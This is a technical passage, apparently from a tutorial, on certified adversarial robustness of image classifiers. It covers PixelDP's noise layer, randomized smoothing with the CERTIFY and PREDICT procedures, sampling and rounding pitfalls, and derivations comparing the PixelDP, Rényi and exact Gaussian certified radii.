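An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and people often use one to remove noise from images. Lecuyer and colleagues put a noise layer inside a small autoencoder and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The classifier receives only the reconstructed image, and post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the combination is private for any classifier. The sensitivity bound is needed only for the few operations before the noise.

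They used this design for the Inception network on ImageNet. The encoder has three convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters of 10 by 10 pixels, and the noise is added after that first layer. After training the autoencoder, they attached a pre-trained Inception network and trained the combination for another 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights fixed. An autoencoder is much smaller than a classifier such as Inception, so it trains much faster, which made it practical for them to build a certified ImageNet model.

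Later defences kept the idea but moved the noise to the pixels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on denoised smoothing, in which a denoiser cleans the noisy image before classification. Current versions of denoised smoothing use diffusion models as the denoiser.

### Training with noise

The proof depends only on the noise at prediction time, so a network trained without noise can still receive valid certificates. However, Lecuyer and colleagues found that removing the noise layer during training left certified accuracy near zero. A network that has never seen noisy inputs classifies them badly, so no class gets the lead over the others that the robustness condition requires. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives the same reason for the poor performance of smoothed classifiers built on ordinary models.

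Training uses the usual procedure with the noise layer switched on. Each training image gets a single draw of noise per step, and the network learns to give the correct label a high score despite the noise. Averaging over many draws happens only at prediction time. The noise layer increased the time for a training step on the CIFAR-10 network from 0.65 seconds to at most 0.66.

Training favors weights that make the noise less disruptive. When the noise is added inside the network rather than to the pixels, the easiest way to do this is to enlarge the features before the noise. If the weights before the noise grow tenfold and the next layer shrinks its inputs tenfold, the network computes the same function with a tenth of the effective noise. The sensitivity also grows tenfold, so noise meant to protect against attacks of size 0.1 now gives the same ε only for attacks of size 0.01.

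Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by holding the sensitivity of g constant. For attacks in the 1-norm, they rescale the columns of W during training. For the 2-norm, they borrow a correction from Cisse and colleagues and apply it after each training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction replaces each singular value s with (1 + β)s − βs³. This leaves a value of 1 unchanged and moves nearby values towards it. With β = 0.5, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.944 and 1.2 becomes 0.936. Repeating the correction until it converged would make the rows of W perpendicular and of length 1, a structure known as a Parseval tight frame.

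Cisse and colleagues apply it only once per training step to save time, so it is not an exact projection. With β = 0.01, one application reduces a singular value of 1.2 only to 1.195. Brau and colleagues note that such methods bring the weights close to the target without strictly enforcing it. The safe course is to compute the sensitivity of the trained layer and use that number in the certificate. If the sensitivity is 1.05 instead of 1, every certified radius shrinks by about 5%.

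Convolutions need an additional step, because Cisse and colleagues apply the correction to the same rearranged filter matrix that makes the shortcut described above inaccurate. They compensate by scaling down the layer's output. Without this scaling, the sensitivity could be well above 1. The first filter in PixelDP's autoencoder moves two pixels at a time, so up to 25 filter positions cover each pixel, and the sensitivity could reach √25 = 5.

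### Why later work prefers the pixels

Noise on the pixels avoids all of these complications, and it works even with a model whose internals are unknown.

For attacks in the 2-norm, adding Gaussian noise after a linear first layer instead of to the pixels cannot raise the best achievable certified radius, provided σ is the same and the layer's sensitivity is at most 1. Such a layer does not amplify pixel noise in any direction. Where it weakens the noise, the classifier can add more, so that the features have exactly the distribution that noise added after the layer would have produced. A classifier that receives noisy pixels can therefore reproduce the class probabilities, and hence the certificate, of any classifier that receives noisy features. Adding the noise after the layer may still save computation or make training easier.

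Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) reduce computation in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* by adding noise to a network's internal features. The layers before the noise run once per image, and only the later layers process every noise draw. To get a certified radius for the image, Zeng et al. certify a radius for the features and divide it by the sensitivity of the earlier layers, which they build to be exactly 1.

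Zeng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, using a network with 18 replaceable units. When they moved the noise from after the first unit to after the thirteenth, the time per image fell from 12.7 to 6.1 seconds and the average certified radius fell from 0.478 to 0.387. Much of the decline comes from constraining the weights, since accuracy dropped from 93% to 79% even without noise. They suggest that constrained layers can express less and are harder to train without batch normalization.

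Their certificate appears to be the last prominent one based on noise calibrated to the sensitivity of hidden layers. Textbooks still cover the idea, and Zhao presents it in 2026. Most similar-sounding research from 2025 and 2026 works differently. For example, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies a network's features, but it adds the noise to the image and places a denoiser in front of the network.

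In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add fresh noise both to the image and inside the layers. Their radius is the gap between the top two average scores divided by 4. This formula relies on the whole network having a sensitivity of at most 2, and it does not depend on the amount of noise. They state that stacking several blocks of sensitivity 2 preserves this bound, although multiplying the sensitivities would give 4 for two blocks and 8 for three.

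Calibrated noise at hidden layers is still used for privacy itself. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes a system that uses it to protect users' prompts while a language model runs partly on untrusted hardware. One component of the model has a much higher sensitivity bound than the others and would need much more noise, so the system leaves it out of the scheme.

The recent work closest to PixelDP's noise layer is *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, including Lecuyer, 2025). It treats a denoiser as a long sequence of differentially private steps, each with its own Gaussian noise. The steps can use the input image repeatedly, which a single noise layer does not allow, and the certificate accounts for every use through composition.

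## Estimating the certificate by repeated sampling

The certificates so far use exact averages of the network's outputs over the noise. We can't compute these averages, because that would mean running the network on every possible noise pattern, so we estimate them by running it many times with fresh noise. The certificate must then allow for the estimation error, and it holds only with a high probability that we choose in advance.

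### Confidence intervals in PixelDP

PixelDP runs the noisy network n times on an image and averages each class's scores. It then puts an interval around each average, wide enough to contain the exact value with high probability. Lecuyer and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent scores between 0 and 1 whatever their distribution. For K classes and a total failure probability τ, each interval extends on both sides of the observed average by

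√(ln(2K/τ) / (2n)).

The K intervals have 2K endpoints in total, and each endpoint gets an equal share, τ/(2K), of the permitted failure probability τ. All the intervals are therefore correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − τ.

With 300 runs, 10 classes and 95% confidence, the error is √(ln 400/600), or about 0.10. Four times as many runs would halve it. The number of classes matters much less. Increasing it to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet raises the error only to 0.13.

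The robustness condition has the same form as before, but it now uses the lower end of the interval for the top class and the upper ends for the other classes. The earlier image, with average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, passes with exact averages because 0.8 exceeds 0.676. After 300 runs, the interval ends are about 0.70 and 0.30, even if the estimates equal the true averages. The right-hand side rises to 0.948, which is above 0.70, so the image gets no certificate. Certifying it would take about 2,700 runs.

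The certified radius shrinks too. For Laplace noise of scale 0.5, the radius of this image falls from 0.35 with exact averages to 0.21 with averages estimated from 300 runs.

### Why votes certify more than scores

Winner-takes-all votes often separate the classes better than graded scores, and they allow tighter confidence intervals. A class's number of wins in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so we can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts that distribution exactly. Its lower end is the smallest winning probability for which the chance of getting at least the observed number of wins is no smaller than the permitted failure probability.

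Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every distribution of scores, including scores that jump between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A class that wins nearly every run has a much steadier count, and the Clopper–Pearson interval shrinks accordingly. If a class wins all 300 runs, its lower bound is 0.98, compared with 0.90 from Hoeffding at the same confidence. (Lecuyer and colleagues also allow empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the observed spread of the scores and so recover some of this advantage for graded scores.)

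The table shows both effects for the earlier example in which class A beats class B by 0.7 to 0.3 in 90% of runs. It assumes ten classes, 95% confidence, Laplace noise of scale 0.5 and estimates equal to the exact averages.

| | Graded scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages for A and B | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Interval ends after 300 runs | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| Radius from exact averages | 0.17 | 0.55 |
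| Radius from 300 runs | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Sampling costs the graded scores almost two thirds of their radius and the votes about a quarter.

### CERTIFY

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* uses votes throughout and separates certification from prediction. Its certification algorithm, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies of the image, usually 100, and note the most frequent class.
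2. Run it on a large number n of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often that class wins.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the class's probability, with failure probability τ, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Otherwise abstain.

The formula in the last step is the exact radius for Gaussian noise when the runner-up may have all the remaining probability.

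The fresh sample in the second step avoids a selection effect. Suppose ten classes each win with probability 0.1. After 100 runs the leader will typically have about 15 votes, because we picked the luckiest of the ten. If we computed an ordinary confidence bound from the same votes, it would be too high too often, because such a bound is valid only if we chose the class beforehand. PixelDP avoids this problem by covering all classes at once, which widens every interval. CERTIFY needs only one bound, because the second sample is independent of the choice.

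If the first step picks a class that is not the most probable one, CERTIFY almost always abstains, because such a class has a probability of at most ½ and the bound therefore exceeds ½ with probability at most τ. Overall, CERTIFY returns a wrong class or too large a radius for a given image with probability at most τ.

The procedure is still standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, the image fingerprints platforms use to recognize known pictures. It computes the lower bound for k wins out of n samples as the τ-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

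Assigning the runner-up all the remaining probability overestimates its share when several classes split that probability. If A wins 45% of runs and no other class wins more than 20%, A is clearly ahead, but CERTIFY abstains. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, bound the runner-up's probability separately. They enlarge the first sample to 1,000 runs to identify the runner-up, which succeeds for about 30% of images, and use the original method for the rest. They report minor improvements in certified accuracy. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives tighter bounds when many classes are bounded at once. Its method typically divides the failure probability among the equivalent of 3 to 5 classes, even on ImageNet, and needs no additional runs.

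A measured certified accuracy may include a few invalid certificates, because each one can fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derive a correction for this. For example, if CERTIFY gives a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images with τ = 0.001, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least 48.0%, with 99.9% confidence. They consider the difference negligible and leave the correction out of their main results.

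### PREDICT

Far fewer runs are enough when we need only the label. The PREDICT algorithm counts votes once and compares the two leading classes. It returns the leader if a two-sided test at level τ rejects the hypothesis that each vote for these classes was equally likely to go to either, and abstains otherwise. The chance that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction is at most τ.

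For example, if 100 votes split 60 to 40, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, so PREDICT abstains at τ = 0.001. It would return the leading class only if that class had at least 67 votes.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy was 65%, 68% and 69% respectively. Most of the abstentions with 100 runs were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so they reduced accuracy only a little.

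### How many runs a radius needs

The number of runs limits the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. If a class wins with probability p, it wins all n runs with probability pⁿ. The lower bound after n unanimous votes is the value of p at which this equals τ, which is τ^(1/n). For τ = 0.001:

| Runs | Lower bound if all agree | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 300 | 0.977 | 2.00σ |
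| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The last tenfold increase in runs adds only 0.54σ to the largest radius that can be certified. This limit applies even to a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. The limit is also why graphs of certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 runs, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

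Sampling only slightly reduces the certified radius of less confident predictions. If the model predicts a class in 80% of 100,000 runs, the lower bound on that class's probability is about 0.796, which reduces the radius by less than 2%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for how the radius and the certified accuracy depend on the number of runs, so the number can be chosen in advance.

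### What the runs cost

PixelDP took 0.01 seconds for a single run on one image and 0.42 seconds for the 300 runs that Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed for a certificate. They found that 25 runs were enough for a prediction without a certificate, which took three times as long as a single run. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them, but the total computation stays the same.

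With 100,000 runs per image, CERTIFY took 15 seconds on a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds on an ImageNet image, using 2019 hardware. At that speed, one graphics card would need about 64 days to certify the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 500 of them. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds with 100 runs.

Newer hardware is faster, but the time sampling takes is still a major obstacle for applications that need quick answers. *RRISE* (2026) describes two ways to sample with fewer runs. One uses fewer runs for easy images than for ambiguous ones, and the other reuses information from certifying a related classifier. *RRISE* itself estimates the radius with a surrogate model.

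*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) builds on the Laplace bridge, a formula that converts a Gaussian distribution over a network's raw scores into a distribution over class probabilities. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates that take less computation and give marginal guarantees, which concern the failure rate over a population of inputs. CERTIFY's guarantee is stronger because it applies to each input separately. It relies on counting actual runs of the network, so a method that replaces the counts with an approximation must bound the approximation's error to give the same guarantee.

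### Attacks on the sampling

Lecuyer and colleagues write that an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same input many times or by gaining control of the source of randomness.

With τ = 0.001, an attacker who submits one image 1,000 times could obtain at least one false certificate with probability up to 63%. Storing and reusing the first answer prevents this for exact repeats, but the attacker can change the image invisibly and try again. Lowering τ is a better remedy. With 100,000 runs, lowering it from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

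Predictable noise is dangerous because the guarantee assumes that the image does not depend on the noise. An attacker who knows the noise can compute the votes in advance and search for an image on which this sample is misleading. Reusing one batch of noise for a whole test set is safe if nobody chose the images with that noise in mind. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that each certificate then remains valid, although failures on different images are no longer independent.

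An attacker may also only want the classifier to abstain. The certificate guarantees that class A stays the most probable class within the radius, but near the edge its lead may be small. If an attack brings A to 51% and B to 49%, PREDICT with 100 runs will nearly always abstain. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggest certifying a radius within which A keeps a chosen margin. With Gaussian noise, guaranteeing that A still has a probability of at least 80% shortens the radius by 0.84σ.

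Däubener and colleagues address a related attack on systems that reject inputs when the network is uncertain. They treat "uncertain" as an additional class and certify a radius within which the prediction keeps its label and stays confident. For the standard smoothed CIFAR-10 model, this stricter requirement lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.4 only from 48.11% to 47.89%. The drop was much larger for a model trained to become uncertain near adversarial examples, from 23.67% to 14.00% at radius 0.8.

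### Discarding uncertain votes

Counting only the confident votes and ignoring runs in which the network is unsure can invalidate the certificate, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies and class A wins nine tenths of the remainder. A's share of the confident votes is 0.9, but the probability that a run is both confident and a vote for A is only 0.09. The proof behind the radius applies to this probability and not to A's share of the confident votes, which is a ratio whose denominator, the share of confident runs, also changes when an attacker alters the image.

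In the simplest example, the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and a filter keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1. Values below −1 count as votes for class 0, and values above 1 count as votes for class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the retained votes, which would give a certified radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

Khilji and colleagues found the same error in released software called AuditVotes. On CIFAR-10, its calculation gives 60.07% of images classified correctly with a radius above 0.5. A valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gives 32.02%, and smoothing without the filter gives 39.17%. They also searched 128 images for failures and confirmed 12 label changes inside the claimed radii. Keeping the discarded runs in the denominator fixes the error without additional runs. The filtered classifier then certifies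 less than the unfiltered one, so the filter seems to offer little benefit here.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the rounded sum can reveal information about the original value, because some sums are possible from one starting value and impossible from another. Ilya Mironov showed the same problem in private statistics in 2012, where the lowest bits of a noisy answer can leak information that the noise should hide.

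Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this trace. It takes a noisy pixel, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back and checks whether the result equals the number it started with. In exact arithmetic, the check always succeeds. On a computer, it succeeds in almost every run if the original pixel was 210/255, but in only 46% of runs if it was 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 runs, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, or 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson bounds. Both radii are too large, because the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, only 0.82 away.

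Smoothing works because the noisy versions of two nearby images overlap, so votes at one image carry information about the other. With rounding, the overlap can almost vanish when an image has thousands of pixel values. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each of these images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal one to pass a robustness test on known images.

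Their repair has two parts. First, the classifier rounds each noisy pixel to a fixed grid, such as the 256 brightness levels extended on both sides. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Second, the program draws the rounded noise directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding noise in ordinary computer arithmetic. This also avoids standard generators of normal random numbers, which introduce their own rounding errors.

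If all images share one batch of noise, the repair raises the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. With fresh noise for every image, the time rises to 31.70 seconds. The repair hardly changes the certified accuracies of ordinary trained networks. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, both versions certify 50.2% of the images tested. There is no sign that rounding has distorted published results for such networks, but the sound version can run almost as fast, so there is little reason to use the unsound one.

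Rounding can also corrupt the calculation of the radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied this in certificates that don't use sampling. For more than half of their random linear classifiers, they found input perturbations that changed the label even though ordinary software measured them as slightly smaller than the computed radius. Subtracting a small safety margin doesn't reliably fix this, because the error depends on the model and the number of operations, and some attacks still succeeded after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. CERTIFY would use it in the last two steps, which turn the vote count into a radius, and report the lower bound on the radius.

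## Why the first privacy bound was loose, and the exact radius that replaced it

CERTIFY computes a radius from a class probability using a formula with neither ε nor δ. PixelDP's formula gives a much smaller radius for the same probability and Gaussian noise. Between early 2018 and early 2019, three papers proved three different radii for the same kind of classifier. In the running example, the last radius is about three and a half times the first because the proofs improved, with no change in the classifier's robustness.

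To compare the two bounds, we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels, measure attacks in the 2-norm, and assume we know p_A and p_B exactly.

### PixelDP's radius in one formula

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter merge the two steps of the earlier Gaussian calculation into

R = max over ε of σε / √(2 ln(1.25 · (1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B))),

where ε may exceed neither 1 nor ½ ln(p_A/p_B). For the running example, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the radius is 0.235σ.

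### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, also certified a classifier that predicts under random noise, but they measured the effect of an attack differently. Differential privacy limits how far the probability of any event can rise. Rényi divergence instead averages a power of the probability ratio over all outcomes. For two distributions P and Q and an order λ > 1, it is

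D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E[(P(z)/Q(z))^λ], with z drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger λ gives more weight to outcomes with extreme ratios.

The proof weighs what an attack can achieve against what it needs. An attack v shifts the distribution of noisy images, and the divergence between the shifted and the original Gaussian is λ‖v‖²/(2σ²). Running the classifier on the noisy images can only reduce this number, because processing never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. To change the prediction, however, the attack has to move the class probabilities by a minimum amount. The cheapest way is to bring A and its runner-up level, and Li and colleagues prove that this requires a divergence of at least

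−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½ · (p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ)))^(1/(1−λ)).

An attack whose divergence stays below this value must fail. Solving for its size gives

R = max over λ of σ · √(−(2/λ) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)).

(The appendix of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* repeats this formula with 1 − λ as the outer exponent in M, which is a misprint for 1/(1 − λ).)

With λ = 2, M is the harmonic mean of the two probabilities. For 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.32, so the attack needs a divergence of −ln 0.64 = 0.446. As a check, moving the class probabilities from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) gives a divergence of ln(0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2) = ln 1.5625 = 0.446. The Gaussians' divergence at this order is ‖v‖²/σ², so the radius is √0.446 · σ = 0.668σ. The best order is close to 1.5 and gives a radius of 0.674σ.

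### The worst classifier is a half-space

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter bound the probability of A directly, without an intermediate measure of divergence. They ask how low an opponent can push that probability around x + v by choosing both the attack v and the base classifier, provided that the classifier still returns A with probability p_A around x.

Every possible noisy image z has one probability density when the true image is x and another when it is x + v. The opponent must assign label A to enough images to reach p_A under the first density, and wants them to count for as little as possible under the second. The best choices are therefore the images with the lowest ratio of the second density to the first. For Gaussian noise this ratio is

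exp((v · (z − x) − ‖v‖²/2) / σ²).

The likelihood ratio at z depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst classifier therefore returns A on a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to v, and another class beyond that boundary in the direction of v.

No other classifier can do worse. Write P(S) for the probability of a region S when the true image is x, and P′(S) when it is x + v. Let S be the half-space with P(S) = p_A, let t be the density ratio on its boundary, and let T be the region that any other classifier labels A, with P(T) ≥ p_A. The ratio is at most t inside S and greater than t outside it, so

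P′(T) − P′(S) = P′(T outside S) − P′(S outside T)
≥ t · [P(T outside S) − P(S outside T)]
= t · [P(T) − P(S)] ≥ 0.

This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Here, a statistical test must decide whether a noisy image came from x or from x + v. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, a threshold on the density ratio detects x + v most often. The worst classifier for the defender is therefore the best test for distinguishing x + v from x. This connection to statistical testing later became the basis for the definition of privacy in f-differential privacy.

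The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of v, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary of A's half-space lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x, and the attack moves the image towards it by ‖v‖. After the attack, the probability of A is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ).

The same argument with the opposite half-space gives the highest probability that the runner-up can reach:

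Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ).

Class A keeps its lead as long as the first number exceeds the second, that is, as long as

‖v‖ < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, Φ⁻¹ is 0.842 and −0.842, so the radius is 0.842σ. An attack of size 0.5σ leaves A with at least 63% of the runs and B with at most 37%. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.21, compared with 0.059 for PixelDP.

The formula does not include the number of pixels or any property of the network, and A does not need a majority of runs for the radius to be positive. For example, the earlier image on which CERTIFY abstains, where A gets 45% of runs and every other class gets at most 20%, has a radius of 0.36σ.

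Two other groups, led by Alexander Levine and Hadi Salman, later gave a more general version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter mention in a footnote. For any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average under the noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. In the example, A's value starts at 0.842 and B's at −0.842. Each can move towards the other by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so they cannot meet until the input has moved at least 0.842σ.

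### The three radii side by side

The following radii are multiples of σ, with the runner-up taking all the remaining probability:

| p_A | PixelDP | Rényi bound | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

The Rényi bound reaches 80% to 83% of the exact radius in every row. PixelDP's radius stays below a third of the exact radius and almost stops growing above 0.95. In a simulation over many pairs of probabilities, Li and colleagues likewise found that their bound was always larger than PixelDP's, and more than twice as large when the two probabilities were far apart.

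The worst-case formula also shows that the older proofs stop certifying the running example while A still has a majority. At PixelDP's radius of 0.235σ, an attacker cannot push A below 73% of the runs, and at the Rényi radius of 0.674σ, A still has at least 57%. The Rényi bound is loose because its proof assumes that the class labels can preserve the whole divergence between the two distributions of noisy images, whereas a single label preserves only part of it.

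Li and colleagues accept that the later Gaussian bound is tighter than theirs, but object that its proof is hard to extend to other norms because it needs noise that is distributed the same way in every direction. This objection applies more to the half-space than to the method, since the lemma holds for any two densities and only the shape of the worst region changes. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoid the lemma by treating the search for the worst classifier as an optimization problem and solving its dual. Their theorem gives the exact radius both for Gaussian noise and for Laplace noise in the 1-norm.

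### What "exact" means

The radius R is exact given only p_A, p_B and σ. For every perturbation v longer than R, in any direction, the half-spaces from the proof give a base classifier that has these probabilities at x but whose smoothed prediction changes at x + v. A method that uses only these values cannot rule out that classifier, so it cannot certify any perturbation longer than R.

If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged, because a Gaussian centred on one side of the decision boundary has more than half of its probability on that side. The certified radius is then exactly the distance from the input to the boundary, and an adversarial example exists just beyond it.

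A neural network is not a half-space, so its smoothed version may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter give an extreme example on the number line. With σ = 1, let the base classifier return B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At 0, the noisy input falls outside this interval with probability 54%, so the smoothed classifier returns A with a certified radius of 0.1. Moving the input in either direction raises that probability, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite.

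Certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network. Zhang and colleagues describe this as choosing which set of functions to search for the worst case. Searching only the actual network would give the exact answer, but this is far too hard to compute. The set of all functions with values between 0 and 1 gives the standard radius. Sets between these two extremes may give useful certificates.

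One such piece of knowledge is the gradient of p_A, or how fast the probability changes as the input starts to move. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p_A and the size of this gradient. The half-space has the steepest gradient possible at a given p_A (0.28/σ at p_A = 0.8), so a smaller measured gradient rules it out. If the gradient is zero, the worst remaining classifier returns A only in a slab centred on x, and the radius at p_A = 0.8 rises from 0.84σ to 1.27σ. In the number-line example, the radius rises from 0.1 to 0.43, still far short of infinity.

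*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* instead uses a limit on the base classifier's sensitivity. This brings back the difficulty of bounding a deep network's sensitivity, which adding noise to the pixels was meant to avoid. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still presents the Gaussian certificate in its original form.

### The textbook noise formula

Most of PixelDP's loss in the running example comes from the formula that converts Gaussian noise into ε and δ. At the certified radius of 0.235σ, the textbook formula gives ε = 0.6 and δ = 0.048. Balle and Wang's exact condition gives a true δ of about 0.0005 for the same ε and shift, which is about ninety times smaller. The robustness condition therefore allows for a much larger difference between the distributions than actually exists.

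Balle and Wang trace the looseness to two shortcuts in the textbook proof. Both concern the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's densities under the two inputs. First, the proof requires that the loss exceed ε with probability at most δ. This condition is stricter than differential privacy, which subtracts e^ε times the other input's probability of producing the same outputs before comparing the result with δ. Second, the proof replaces the normal distribution's tail with a simpler upper bound.

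The first shortcut is worst when ε is small. For any two different inputs, the privacy loss of Gaussian noise is positive at least half the time, so the textbook argument cannot establish ε = 0 with any δ below ½. Yet Balle and Wang show that σ = Δ/(2δ) is enough for exactly that. If we put their rule into PixelDP's robustness condition with ε = 0, the certified radius becomes

R = σ · (p_A − p_B).

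For the running example, this radius is 0.6σ, about two and a half times PixelDP's optimized radius, and it comes from simple subtraction with no parameter to tune. Using the exact δ instead of L/(2σ) raises the radius to 0.77σ, still with ε = 0.

The textbook formula fails differently for confident predictions. Its limit of ε ≤ 1 causes the cap of 0.57σ, but ignoring the limit would make the certificate invalid. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a shift of 3.2σ, but the true δ for that shift is about 0.04. Balle and Wang prove that changing the constant cannot fix the formula, because its σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, while for large ε and any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε).

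Privacy researchers repaired this too. In *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism*, Phan, Vu and colleagues (2019) derived a tighter robustness bound and a noise formula that holds for every positive ε. They used the formula to add noise to a network's first hidden layer.

### The inequality for "not A"

Even with perfect calibration, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of only 0.77σ, when 0.84σ is possible. At p_A = 0.99 the gap is much wider, 1.32σ instead of 2.33σ. The remaining loss occurs because PixelDP applies the privacy inequality to the event that A wins instead of the event that A does not win.

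Laplace noise isolates the effect, because δ is zero and the calibration does not contribute to the looseness. Take p_A = 0.8 and ε = 0.5. PixelDP uses the fact that the probability of A can shrink by a factor of at most e^0.5 = 1.649, so at least 0.8/1.649 = 0.485 remains. The same guarantee also applies to the event "not A". Its probability starts at 0.2 and can grow to at most 0.2 × 1.649 = 0.330, so A keeps at least 0.670, which is a much stronger bound.

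In general, the probability of A after an attack is at least 1 − e^ε · (1 − p_A), and the runner-up's is at most e^ε · p_B. A keeps its lead if

1 − e^ε · (1 − p_A) > e^ε · p_B.

Laplace noise on the pixels again gives ε = L/b, and solving for L gives

L < −b · ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the bound becomes −b · ln(2(1 − p_A)). This gives the running example a radius of 0.916b, compared with 0.693b from PixelDP's condition.

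Li and colleagues report the same formula and derive it by letting the Rényi order λ go to infinity. In this limit, the divergence between two Laplace distributions is ‖v‖₁/b, which is the ε of ordinary differential privacy. For Laplace noise, their proof therefore uses the same information about the noise as PixelDP, and the whole gain comes from what they infer about the classes.

A one-pixel classifier shows that the two-class bound cannot be improved. Suppose the pixel's value is 0 and the classifier returns B whenever the noisy value exceeds a threshold s. Laplace noise exceeds s with probability ½ · e^(−s/b), which equals 0.2 at s = b · ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916b. If an attacker raises the pixel by that amount, the noisy value is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the two classes tie. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same radius from their dual problem and prove that it is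 tight.

With more than two classes, the new formula does not always give the larger radius. If A has probability 0.4 and the runner-up 0.3, it gives 0.105b, while PixelDP's ½b · ln(p_A/p_B) gives 0.144b. The new formula uses only the limit on how fast probabilities can grow, but when A is far from a majority, the limit on how fast they can shrink gives a tighter bound on A's probability. Both radii are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

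### One pair in place of a curve

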